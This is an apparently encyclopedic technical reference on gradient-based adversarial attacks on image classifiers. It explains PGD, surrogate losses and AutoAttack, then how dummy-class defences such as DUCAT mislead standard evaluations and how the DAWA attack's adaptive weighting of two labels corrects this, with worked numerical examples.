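# Adaptive weighting of several labels in gradient-based adversarial attacks

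## How does a gradient attack work, and when does it count as a success?

An adversarial attack on an image classifier makes small, deliberate changes to a picture so that the classifier gives it a wrong label. Gradient attacks use calculus to compute those changes from the classifier's parameters. Most of them lower the score of a single label, the correct one. Adaptive weighting of several labels is a variant for classifiers in which more than one output stands for the correct answer. The attack lowers several scores together and recalculates the weight of each at every step. The main example is the Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA; Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which modifies an older method, projected gradient descent, and can fail in most of the same ways.

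### Scores, labels and the allowed change

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs used in many of these experiments, has ten labels, including "cat", "ship" and "truck". The network first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each of the $K$ labels. The softmax function turns these logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The classifier predicts the label with the largest logit, which also has the largest probability. The true label, $y$, is the one the dataset gives for the picture.

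The attacker may change the picture only within a set range, since otherwise they could replace the cat with a truck. The usual range is the $\ell_\infty$ ball, which lets each number in the picture change by at most $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, $\epsilon$ is usually 8/255. Each pixel has three colour values (red, green and blue), which image files store as whole numbers from 0 to 255 and networks usually receive divided by 255. A colour value may therefore rise or fall by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the scale, so a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels, which gives 3,072 colour values, and the attack may change all of them at once.

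This is a narrow picture of what real attackers do, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They defend it by arguing that a model that fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. They also recommend the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the whole defence, including the network's architecture and parameters. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that nobody should rely on keeping a system's design secret. The practical benefit for the attacker is access to gradients.

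### One step of projected gradient descent

Misclassification is a yes-or-no fact, and almost any tiny change to a picture leaves that fact as it was. It therefore gives no hint about which way to go. An attack optimises a stand-in, the surrogate loss $L$, which varies gradually and tends to grow as the prediction gets worse. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the attack to defend against, repeats one update:

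$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_k), y))\big)$$

The calculation starts at the right end of the update formula, where the attack runs the current picture $x_k$ through the network $f$ and computes the loss. A backward pass then gives the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise if each colour value increased slightly. Training also uses a backward pass to adjust the network's weights, but the attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each gradient entry, so every colour value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount, the step size $\alpha$. Finally, the projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the allowed range back to the edge of that range.

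Suppose a colour value was 100 in the original picture and is now 107, and the step is 2 levels. If the gradient is positive, the step raises the value to 109 and the projection returns it to 108, the highest value allowed. If the gradient is negative, the value drops to 105 and the projection leaves it unchanged. Values must also stay within the colour scale, so a value of 3 can fall only to 0. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* that the procedure is really gradient ascent, since the loss goes up, but they keep the usual name, projected gradient descent.

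Mądry and colleagues also used the attack to build a defence called adversarial training, which runs the attack on the training pictures and teaches the network to give the altered versions their true labels. It looks for weights $\theta$ that solve $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\,[\max_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)]$, where the attack handles the inner maximization over allowed changes $\delta$ and ordinary training handles the outer minimization.

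Each update is one iteration, and the number of iterations affects how far the attack lowers accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way labelled 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly. A single step of 8 levels reduced accuracy to 56.1%, seven steps of 2 levels reduced it to 50.0%, and twenty steps of 2 levels reduced it to 45.8%. Seven steps of 2 levels cover at most 14 levels, too few to cross the 16-level range, whereas twenty can cross it with some steps left to reverse direction.

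The starting point also matters. PGD usually begins from a random point inside the allowed range, and a restart is a new run from another random point. An attacker who makes several runs needs only one to succeed. Gowal and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with three labels in which half of the starting points lead to a local peak in the loss where the prediction is still correct. One run therefore succeeds half the time, and at least one of two runs succeeds 75% of the time.

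It is less clear how much this matters for real networks. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. This suggests that restarts should hardly help, but on their network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 91.8% with one run of 100 steps to 89.3% with twenty such runs. Presumably some pictures are so close to being misclassified that a small difference in loss determines whether the attack succeeds.

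### What the loss rewards

The most common surrogate is cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers usually minimise in training and that the attack maximises:

$$L_{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

The margin loss compares the true label with its strongest rival and ignores all the others. It goes back to Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*:

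$$L_{margin} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which divides this margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. This division keeps the loss unchanged when all the logits are multiplied by the same positive constant.

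Three logits are enough to show how these losses differ. Let A be the true label and B and C the wrong ones.

| Logits of A, B, C | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1 (start) | 0.35 | −1.0 | −0.33 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 0.55 | −1.0 | −1.00 |
| 4, 3.4, 1 | 0.47 | −0.6 | −0.20 |
| 3, 3.5, 1 | 1.02 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

In the second row, C has gained two points, but the picture is no closer to being misclassified because A still leads its closest rival by one. Cross-entropy rises anyway, and by more than in the third row, where B has closed part of the gap. The margin loss is unchanged in the second row and rises in the third. DLR falls in the second row because its denominator has shrunk. In the last row, B has overtaken A, so the attack has succeeded. The margin loss and DLR turn positive exactly when this happens, but there is no fixed value of cross-entropy at which an attack succeeds.

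This pattern comes from the gradients of the two losses, which *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compares. Cross-entropy pushes the true logit down and pushes each wrong logit up in proportion to that label's current probability. At the starting row, the weights are −0.29 on A, +0.26 on B and +0.04 on C. The margin loss puts −1 on A, +1 on B and 0 on C. Spreading the push across several wrong labels keeps more of them available as targets but makes it harder to concentrate on the one that would succeed.

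Neither cross-entropy nor DLR is the stronger loss on every model, so a single loss is a weak basis for judging an unfamiliar defence. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred labels. With the same number of steps, cross-entropy lowered accuracy to 44.06% and DLR lowered it to 39.59%. Xie and colleagues ran plain PGD with both losses on 29 of the most robust public models. DLR was stronger on all eighteen CIFAR models, but cross-entropy was stronger on eight of the eleven models for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with a thousand labels, mostly by less than a point.

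### Labels to avoid and target labels

The attacks so far are untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted attack picks one wrong label $t$ in advance and tries to raise its score, for instance by maximising $z_t - z_y$. In the starting row above, this difference is −1 for B and −3 for C. An attack aimed at C may fail even when one aimed at B would easily succeed, so evaluators often run targeted attacks against several wrong labels in turn.

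Untargeted attacks are in theory easier, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless advise trying both. Untargeted attacks typically lower confidence in the correct label, while targeted attacks raise confidence in another. Lowering confidence in the correct label may not change the prediction, because the lost probability can spread across many other labels without making any of them the most likely.

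A label to avoid is one the attack pushes the input away from, and a target label is a wrong label it pushes the input towards. An ordinary untargeted attack has one label to avoid and no fixed target label. Maximising $z_t - z_y$ involves a target label, $t$, and a label to avoid, $y$. Yu and colleagues write that their attack "targets" both the true label and a second label, but it pushes the input away from both, so both are labels to avoid in this report's terms.

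### What a failed attack proves

For an ordinary classifier an untargeted attack succeeds when the altered picture lies within the allowed range and some wrong label outscores the true one:

$$z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i < 0$$

The condition assumes that each label has a single output. This is false when a defence adds dummy classes, which are extra outputs that the defence maps to the real labels they are paired with. Targeted attacks formally have a stricter test, that the prediction equals $t$, but evaluators measuring robustness accept any wrong label.

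Two statistics summarise an attack's results over a test set. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of the full test set that the model still classifies correctly under attack, and attack success rate as the share of initially correctly classified pictures that the attack makes the model misclassify. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 450 of those, robust accuracy is 45% (450 of 1,000) and the attack success rate is 50% (450 of 900).

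When an attack succeeds, anyone can verify the result by checking the altered picture. But an attack can also miss harmful changes that exist within the allowed range, because it has too few steps, an unlucky start or an unsuitable loss. Robust accuracy measured in this way is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. In one extreme case reported by Croce and Hein, a CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy against a PGD variant with cross-entropy but 0.00% against the same variant with a targeted form of DLR, with the same network and allowed range. A third attack, which used no gradients, reduced accuracy to 35.82%, so it also beat the cross-entropy attack. Carlini and colleagues regard it as a warning sign when a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one, because the gradients are then probably misleading.

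Errors of this kind have a long history. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) recalls that 13 defences published after evaluation guidelines had already come out still reported too much robustness. Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble that needs no tuning and has become the standard test. It has four parts:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, untargeted. Auto-PGD is PGD with momentum and a step size that starts at $2\epsilon$ and halves when progress stalls.
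- Auto-PGD with the targeted form of DLR, run against nine wrong labels.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the prediction, also run against nine wrong labels.
- Square Attack, a random search that queries the model up to 5,000 times and needs only its output scores.

Each run of the first three parts takes 100 iterations. A picture counts as broken if any of the four parts makes the model misclassify it. For 48 of 49 published models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the drop was only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

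AutoAttack's figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein offer it as a minimal test. Xie and colleagues combined 17 attacks and lowered one leading CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy from AutoAttack's 68.06% to 67.07%. For the other nine models, the extra drop was under 0.2 points. These small drops are reassuring for conventional defences, but they provide little evidence about new kinds of defence, because nobody designed these attacks for them.

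One way to check an attack is to test it on a problem with a known answer. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes building a near-copy of the defence with an adversarial example planted inside the allowed range. If an attack misses the planted example, it is too weak to show that the original defence is robust. Passing the test does not prove that the attack finds every adversarial example.

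Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robustness. For one MNIST model in Croce and Hein's comparison, the defence's own paper reported 96.38% robust accuracy, AutoAttack lowered that to 93.96%, and formal verification guarantees at least 93.32%, so the true value lies between 93.32% and 93.96%. Few networks have such tight bounds, because verification often requires too much computation even for networks of modest size.

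## Why can pushing away from the true label alone fail?

An ordinary untargeted attack treats every output except the true one as a wrong answer. It makes progress whenever the true logit falls relative to the others, whichever of them rises. This can fail when a network has extra outputs that also represent the right answer, because the attack may move an image from one correct output to another without changing the system's label.

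Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, built a defence with such outputs, Dummy Classes-based Adversarial Training (DUCAT). It pairs each class with a dummy class and trains the network to put attacked pictures in the dummy classes. Their stated aim was to make robust networks more accurate on ordinary pictures.

### The case for a second class

Adversarial training makes a network more robust but less accurate on unaltered pictures. Wang and colleagues report that most methods still reduce this "clean" accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and that the best robust accuracy has risen by only about a point a year since 2018. They suspected that the training labels were the cause, because it may be too strict to require the network to still label a picture of a cat as "cat" after an attack has altered it.

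To test this, they trained four copies of ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, each with a different adversarial training method. They attacked each network with ten steps of PGD. For more than 80% of the test pictures, the attack fooled either all four networks or none of them. It fooled all four on up to 40% of the pictures. It fooled each network on 46% to 48% of the pictures, so if the networks' errors had been independent, it would have fooled all four on only about 5%.

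The pattern also held when the attacker worked on a different network from the one under test. Wang and colleagues attacked one of the four networks and tested the resulting pictures on the other three. The pictures usually succeeded or failed against those three as they had against the first.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from a rule all four methods share, that an attacked picture keeps its original class. The overlap fits that explanation, but it could also arise because the networks had the same architecture and learned from the same pictures. The networks also mislabel 17% to 22% of the test set when it is not attacked, so some of the 40% are probably pictures that are hard to classify even without an attack.

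In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025), two of the same researchers, later measured how far an attack shifts the logits of an adversarially trained network. The logits shifted less for hard pictures, which the network fails to defend, than for those it defends successfully. If the network had failed to learn the hard pictures, their logits should have shifted more. Wang and Liu argue that training already fits these pictures too closely, and that the problem is the position of the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. Their remedy adds no classes. The shift could also be smaller because a picture that starts near the boundary needs only a small shift to cross it. Still, the result weakens the claim that attacked pictures need a class of their own because the original class is too hard to learn.

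The idea of a second class also predates DUCAT. A year earlier, in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, Levi and Kontorovich (2023) split every class into one for clean images and one for adversarial images. They argued that a network can learn two simple boundaries more easily than one complicated boundary around both.

### From C classes to 2C outputs

DUCAT doubles the last layer of the network, so a problem with $C$ classes gets $2C$ outputs. Output $k$ stands for class $k$, and output $k+C$ is the dummy for that class. In CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, if "cat" is output 4, its dummy is output 14. The change added less than 20% to training time in all of Wang and colleagues' comparisons.

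Training requires a target value for every output. The usual target is one-hot, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for everything else. DUCAT uses a soft label that can divide the 1 between a class and its dummy, which Wang and colleagues call a two-hot label. These are their settings for a cat:

| Training picture | Weight on cat | Weight on dummy cat | Weight on the other 18 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
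| Unaltered | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Attacked | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The general method also allows some weight on the original class for attacked pictures. With these settings there is none, so only the unaltered pictures really have a two-hot label. The training loss is cross-entropy against both targets, and the unaltered picture $x$ and its attacked version $x'$ count equally:

$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(0.75 \log p_y(x) + 0.25 \log p_{y+C}(x)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_{y+C}(x')$$

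The 0.25 weight trains the network to treat the dummy cat as an acceptable second choice for a cat, and a much better one than "truck". Results varied only mildly with the exact weights. The best weights were 0.7 to 0.8 on the original class for unaltered pictures and 0.9 to 1 on the dummy class for attacked ones.

These labels apply only late in training. On CIFAR-10, the network first gets 105 epochs (passes over the training set) of conventional adversarial training, in which an attacked cat still counts as a cat, and then 25 epochs with the new labels. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest DUCAT as a quick upgrade for networks that have already had adversarial training.

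When the system is in use, it finds the largest of the $2C$ logits and converts a dummy class back to its partner:

$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} g & \text{if } g \le C \\ g - C & \text{if } g > C \end{cases} \qquad \text{where } g = \arg\max_{i=1,\dots,2C} z_i$$

A picture assigned to output 14 thus gets label 4, "cat". Wang and colleagues describe this as detecting a possible attack and recovering the original label. Levi and Kontorovich take the larger probability in each pair and then choose the best pair, which gives the same answer. Both defences convert the network's outputs to labels outside the calculation that gives an attacker gradients, so it matters whether the attacker knows which outputs belong together.

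### A version that only looked robust

Wang and colleagues report that the defence failed without the quarter of the weight assigned to the dummy for unaltered pictures. They trained a toy version with hard labels, so an unaltered cat was labelled entirely "cat" and an attacked cat entirely "dummy cat". It reached surprisingly high accuracy on unaltered pictures and under ten-step PGD, the kind of attack used in its training, but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack.

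They attribute this to overfitting. The toy network had learned to recognise the pictures its training attack produced and send them to the right dummy class, but this helped little against pictures from other attacks.

The finished version can have the same problem. When Wang and colleagues introduced the new labels at epoch 100 instead of 105, accuracy was up to 20 points lower under AutoAttack than under ten-step PGD. When they waited until epoch 120, the network had too little time to learn, and both clean and robust accuracy were disappointing.

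Hard labels do not always lead to collapse. Levi and Kontorovich also used them, and their CIFAR-10 network kept about 40% accuracy under AutoAttack. But their training attacks were more varied. Each aimed at a random output outside the picture's own pair, so the adversarial classes contained pictures pushed in many directions. This may explain the difference, although the two experiments also used different networks and training schedules.

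The toy version shows how misleading a single attack can be. Wang and colleagues used AutoAttack to distinguish real robustness from false robustness, which was a reasonable choice in 2024. But AutoAttack's untargeted parts also try only to move an image away from the true label, which is the wrong goal for a network with dummy classes.

### Two conditions for success

The ordinary condition for a successful attack, $z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i < 0$, counts every other output as wrong. In a DUCAT network, those outputs include $y+C$, which the system converts back to $y$. Yu and colleagues therefore give a stricter condition, which treats the true label and its dummy as one merged class:

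$$\max(z_y, z_{y+C}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\,y+C\}} z_i < 0$$

Under this merged condition, some remaining output must score higher than both members of the pair. That output may be a dummy. If the dummy dog scores highest on a picture of a cat, the system classifies the picture as "dog" and the attack has succeeded. Every picture that meets the merged condition also meets the ordinary one, because an output that scores higher than both members of the pair scores higher than the true label, but some pictures meet only the ordinary condition.

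Suppose the true label starts with a logit of 5, its dummy with 3 and the strongest wrong class with 2. An attack changes these to 2.5, 4 and 3.5. The last row of the table shows what would have happened if the dummy had stayed at 3.

| | True | Dummy | Wrong | Ordinary margin | Merged margin | System's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Right |
| After the attack | 2.5 | 4 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | Right |
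| Same, but dummy stays at 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | Wrong |

In the middle row, the true label is 1.5 below its strongest rival, so the ordinary condition holds. But that rival is the dummy, which is 0.5 ahead of the wrong class. The network outputs the dummy and the system converts it back, so the final answer is correct.

By the usual measures, this attack went very well. If these three outputs were the only ones, it would have lowered the probability of the true label from 84% to 12% and raised cross-entropy from 0.17 to 2.10. But lowering the true logit further, even to zero, would not help by itself, because the wrong class's logit now has to exceed the dummy's logit of 4, and the true logit no longer affects the merged margin.

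### Why the gradient leads to the dummy

DUCAT's training makes an attack unlikely to avoid the dummy class by luck. If a network matches its training target for an unaltered cat image exactly, it assigns a probability of 0.75 to "cat" and 0.25 to the dummy. The ratio of the two probabilities is 3, so the cat logit is only $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ above the dummy logit. The other outputs have probabilities near zero and much lower logits, so the dummy is already the second-highest output before the attack begins. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that each dummy class is the easiest attack target for images from its original class.

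Both common losses then push towards the dummy. For this idealised cat, cross-entropy puts weights of −0.25 on "cat", +0.25 on the dummy and almost zero on "dog" and "ship". The margin loss pushes up only the dummy. Real networks do not match their targets exactly, so under cross-entropy other classes get some of the push, but the dummy starts with a large advantage.

Training on attacked pictures adds to that advantage. In the last part of training, the network is trained on cat pictures that an attack has altered, and it learns to raise the dummy cat's logit in response. A similar attack later makes the kind of change that the network has learned to associate with the dummy.

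More iterations may not move the image out of the dummy class. In the example, where the logits are 2.5, 4 and 3.5, cross-entropy puts weights of −0.88 on the true label, +0.55 on the dummy and +0.33 on the wrong class. The attack therefore pushes the wrong class up, but less hard than the dummy, which the wrong class needs to overtake.

Both the stopping test and the loss can cause failure. An attack that stops as soon as the ordinary condition holds can return an image that the system still labels correctly. Checking the system's final answer instead can fix this, but the loss still rewards a higher dummy logit, so the attack may continue in the same unhelpful direction. The attack needs a loss that treats both the true label and the dummy as labels to avoid.

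Levi and Kontorovich had noticed the problem while designing their defence. They warned that untargeted PGD could push an image into the adversarial class paired with its true label, which would make the attack a poor source of training examples. This was one reason they used targeted attacks and excluded both classes in the pair as targets. They also suggested restricting untargeted attacks to the original classes.

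Yu and colleagues call the dummy class a "safe sink" and write that such defences can deliberately exploit weaknesses in the standard tests. A defence can also do this unintentionally. Wang and colleagues trained a network to send attacked pictures to a harmless output, and it also sends the pictures from an evaluator's attack there.

### The reported gain

Wang and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 with PGD adversarial training to the same network with DUCAT added. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.74% to 58.61%, averaged over three runs.

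The gain in clean accuracy is measured without any attack, so a better attack cannot reduce it. The gain in robust accuracy is less certain because it depends on AutoAttack finding most of the pictures that would fool the whole system. It is also unusually large, at nearly twelve points, in a field where Wang and colleagues put normal progress at about one point a year.

AutoAttack reduced accuracy from 88.81% to 58.61%, breaking about 30 of every 100 test pictures, so pushing the true label down sometimes lets a wrong class overtake the dummy as well. But 58.61% is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Yu and colleagues measured 29.52% when they attacked the same defence with a loss that pushes both labels down.

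## How does an attack weigh two labels while it runs?

An image fools a dummy-class defence when some other output has a higher logit than both the true label and its dummy. Yu and colleagues derive DAWA's loss by rewriting this condition into a form whose gradient lowers both logits. The loss has one weight, which the attack recalculates from the network's outputs at every step.

### From a switch to a sliding weight

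Let $d = y + C$ be the index of the dummy and $r$ the strongest output outside the pair. The merged margin is then

$$\max(z_y, z_d) - z_r = a\,(z_y - z_r) + (1-a)(z_d - z_r)$$

where $a$ is 1 if the true label has the higher logit of the two and 0 otherwise. This changes nothing yet, because $a$ only selects the larger of two margins. In the earlier example with logits of 5, 3 and 2, the two margins are 3 and 1, so $a$ is 1.

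Yu and colleagues see two faults in the switch. It lets the attack work on only one label at a time, and it treats a lead of 0.01 exactly like a lead of 2. They replace it with a logistic curve:

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\,(z_y - z_d)}}$$

The constant $c$, which cannot be negative, sets how sharply the weight responds to the gap between the two logits. These are the resulting weights on the true label:

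| True logit minus dummy logit | c = 0.1 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1.5 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

With $c$ near 0, both labels get about half the weight, whatever the network's outputs are. With a very large $c$, the attack again switches nearly all the weight from one label to the other. Yu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 100 and found that a moderate value worked best, about 2 for one of the defences.

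They also replace each margin with a cross-entropy, which gives the loss that DAWA maximises:

$$L_{DAWA} = -a \log p_y - (1-a) \log p_d$$

DAWA divides all the logits by the gap between the two largest before computing the two cross-entropies. This guards against the rounding errors that Yu (2025) analyses in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. The formulas and examples below omit this division.

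Replacing the margins with cross-entropy makes the two halves of DAWA's loss work against each other. The margin $z_y - z_r$ does not include the dummy logit, so reducing the margin does not favor raising that logit. By contrast, cross-entropy for the true label favors a higher dummy logit, and cross-entropy for the dummy label favors a higher true logit. The weight therefore determines which label's logit falls.

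### What each weight does to the logits

The calculations from here through the part on detaching the weight are this reference's own, not Yu and colleagues'.

They start from the gradient of cross-entropy, which Croce and Hein write out. Cross-entropy for one label pushes that label's logit by $p - 1$, which is negative, and pushes every other logit $i$ up by $p_i$. Taking $a$ times this gradient for the true label plus $1-a$ times the gradient for the dummy gives

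$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p_y - a, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_d} = p_d - (1-a), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i \ \text{ for all others}$$

Suppose the network gives the true label a probability of 0.8, the dummy 0.1 and a single wrong class the remaining 0.1.

| Weights on true label and dummy | Push on true label | Push on dummy | Push on wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
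| 1 and 0 (true label alone) | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| 0.889 and 0.111 (c = 1) | −0.089 | −0.011 | +0.1 |
| 0.985 and 0.015 (c = 2) | −0.185 | +0.085 | +0.1 |

In the first row, half of the upward push goes to the dummy label. Equal weights are worse here because they raise the true label, which already has the highest probability. This happens because the cross-entropy for the dummy is large and strongly pushes up the other outputs, of which the true label is the most probable. Only the weights in the third row lower both labels.

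The wrong class gets a push of +0.1 in every row. Since the pushes always add up to zero and the weights affect only the pair's outputs, the weights only determine how the two members of the pair split the matching −0.1.

Both labels get a downward push only if $p_y - a$ and $p_d - (1-a)$ are both negative, which means

$$p_y < a < 1 - p_d$$

In the example, the weight on the true label must be between 0.8 and 0.9. The width of this window is $1 - p_y - p_d$, the total probability of all the wrong outputs, so it narrows as the network becomes more confident in the right answer. If the pair's probabilities were 0.88 and 0.11, the weight would have to be between 0.88 and 0.89. If they were 0.3 each, the weight could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, so equal weights would work well.

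The window also moves as the attack proceeds. In the earlier example, an attack changed the logits of the true label, its dummy and the wrong class from 5, 3 and 2 to 2.5, 4 and 3.5. At the start, the window runs from 0.84 to 0.89, and $c = 1$ gives a weight of 0.88. After the change, the dummy has the highest logit and the window runs from 0.12 to 0.45. The two windows do not overlap, so no fixed weight suits both moments. Keeping the weight at 0.88 would push the dummy up by 0.43, while the recalculated weight of 0.18 pushes the dummy down by 0.27 and the true label down by 0.06.

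A weight outside the window can still be reasonable. The merged margin depends on whichever member of the pair is ahead, and in the table the true label is far ahead. The distance between the true label and the wrong class shrinks by 0.3 in the first row and by only 0.189 in the third. The dummy can rise without harm until it overtakes the true label. A $c$ somewhat above 1 could therefore plausibly work better than one that always lowers both labels, as long as the weight moves to the dummy before the dummy has gained too much. DAWA's rescaling complicates the comparison further because it changes the probabilities that set the window but not the logit gap that sets the weight.

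A hard switch reacts too late. Suppose the true label has a logit of 3.1, the dummy 3.0 and the wrong class 2.0, and each logit moves by exactly the amount of its push. The switch puts all the weight on the true label. Its logit falls to 2.55, but the dummy's rises to 3.40 and the wrong class's only to 2.15, so the merged margin, which the attack tries to shrink, grows from 1.10 to 1.26. With $c = 1$, the true label gets a weight of 0.52 and the dummy 0.48, both of their logits fall slightly, and the margin shrinks to 0.87.

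Real attacks cannot move logits independently. They change pixels, and the gradient for the pixels is the sum of each push times that logit's own gradient:

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - a)\nabla_x z_y + (p_d - 1 + a)\nabla_x z_d + \sum_{i \notin \{y,d\}} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

A logit with a small downward push may still rise if it responds to the same pixels as the wrong class. The window therefore gives the direction in which the loss pushes the logit, and the network determines how far the logit can move that way.

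### The pair as a single class

The weights for $c = 1$ always fall inside the window, for a simple reason. The system treats the true label and its dummy as one answer, and the probability of that answer is $p_y + p_d$. The obvious loss for a merged class is its own cross-entropy:

$$L_{merged} = -\log(p_y + p_d) = -\log\left(e^{z_y} + e^{z_d}\right) + \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

This formula contains no weights. But its derivative with respect to the true logit is

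$$\frac{\partial L_{merged}}{\partial z_y} = p_y - \frac{e^{z_y}}{e^{z_y} + e^{z_d}} = p_y - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_y - z_d)}}$$

and the last fraction is DAWA's weight with $c = 1$. The same calculation for the dummy gives $p_d - (1-a)$, and every other output gets $p_i$. These are the pushes from DAWA's loss. Without the rescaling and with $c = 1$, then, DAWA takes exactly the steps of an ordinary cross-entropy attack on the merged class.

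In that case, the two downward pushes simplify to $-a(1-s)$ and $-(1-a)(1-s)$, where $s = p_y + p_d$. Neither can be positive, and they add up to $s - 1$, split between the two labels in proportion to their probabilities. In the example, the true label gets eight ninths of the total push of −0.1.

A network that perfectly matches DUCAT's training target for an unaltered picture gives the true label 0.75 and the dummy 0.25. With $c = 1$, the attack's weights are also 0.75 and 0.25, so it maximises the same loss that the defence minimised for unaltered pictures. No probability is left for the wrong outputs, so the window closes completely and every push is zero. Trained networks do leave some probability for the wrong outputs, but when they leave very little, the gradient of this loss is very small.

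The result extends to any number of labels to avoid. If $S$ is the set of those labels, the cross-entropy of the merged class is $-\log \sum_{i \in S} p_i$, and the weights that give the same gradient are a softmax over $S$ alone:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{c z_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{c z_j}}, \quad i \in S, \qquad \text{with } c = 1$$

The attack pushes each label in $S$ by $p_i - w_i$, so a label goes down only if its weight exceeds its probability. For two labels, the softmax is the logistic curve above. DAWA uses other values of $c$ to make the weighting sharper or flatter for larger groups.

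### An earlier test with five labels

The merged loss is older than DAWA. In *Superclass Adversarial Attack*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2022) wanted attacks that cause serious mistakes, such as a self-driving car mistaking a cat for a speed-limit sign, rather than minor ones, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a Siamese cat. They counted an attack as successful only if the predicted label fell outside the true label's superclass, a group of similar classes. CIFAR-100 has 20 superclasses of five classes each, so an attack has five labels to avoid.

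They compared many losses on an adversarially trained network that classified 76.5% of unaltered pictures correctly. Each attack ran for 100 steps with changes of up to 8/255. The table gives the share of pictures the network still classified correctly after each attack, so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

| Labels the attack pushes away from | Cross-entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| True label only | 43.1% | 47.6% |
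| Whichever of the five has the highest logit | 34.6% | 28.2% |
| All five, equal weights | 72.1% | 35.4% |
| All five, softmax weights | 27.1% | 27.8% |

With cross-entropy, equal weights almost disabled the attack. It did far worse than an attack that ignored the groups, and more steps hardly helped. A one-step attack left 73.2%, and a separate ten-step attack left 72.1%. Kumano and colleagues explain that the separate cross-entropies are "in mutual conflict", because each one raises the labels that the others lower. By the condition on the weights, an attack with five equal weights of 0.2 raises any label whose probability is above 20%, which presumably includes the leading label for most correctly classified pictures.

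The softmax row under cross-entropy is the merged loss, which Kumano and colleagues define from the summed probability. Attacks using it left the model 45 points less accurate than attacks using equal weights. On ImageNet, where their groups had fewer than two classes on average, the difference in accuracy was much smaller, 37.2% against 23.7%. This fits the explanation, because a group with one class has no conflict.

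The second row corresponds to DAWA's hard switch. Kumano and colleagues attribute its weakness to oscillation, since lowering the leading label can raise another member of the group, which then takes the lead. The switch was 7.5 points worse than softmax weights under cross-entropy but only 0.4 points worse under the margin loss. That fits the arithmetic above, because cross-entropy raises the labels that the switch ignores, while the margin loss leaves them alone. It also suggests that smoothing helps DAWA partly by fixing a problem that the change to cross-entropy introduced. Yu and colleagues do not report a version of DAWA that keeps the margins, so this remains a guess for dummy classes.

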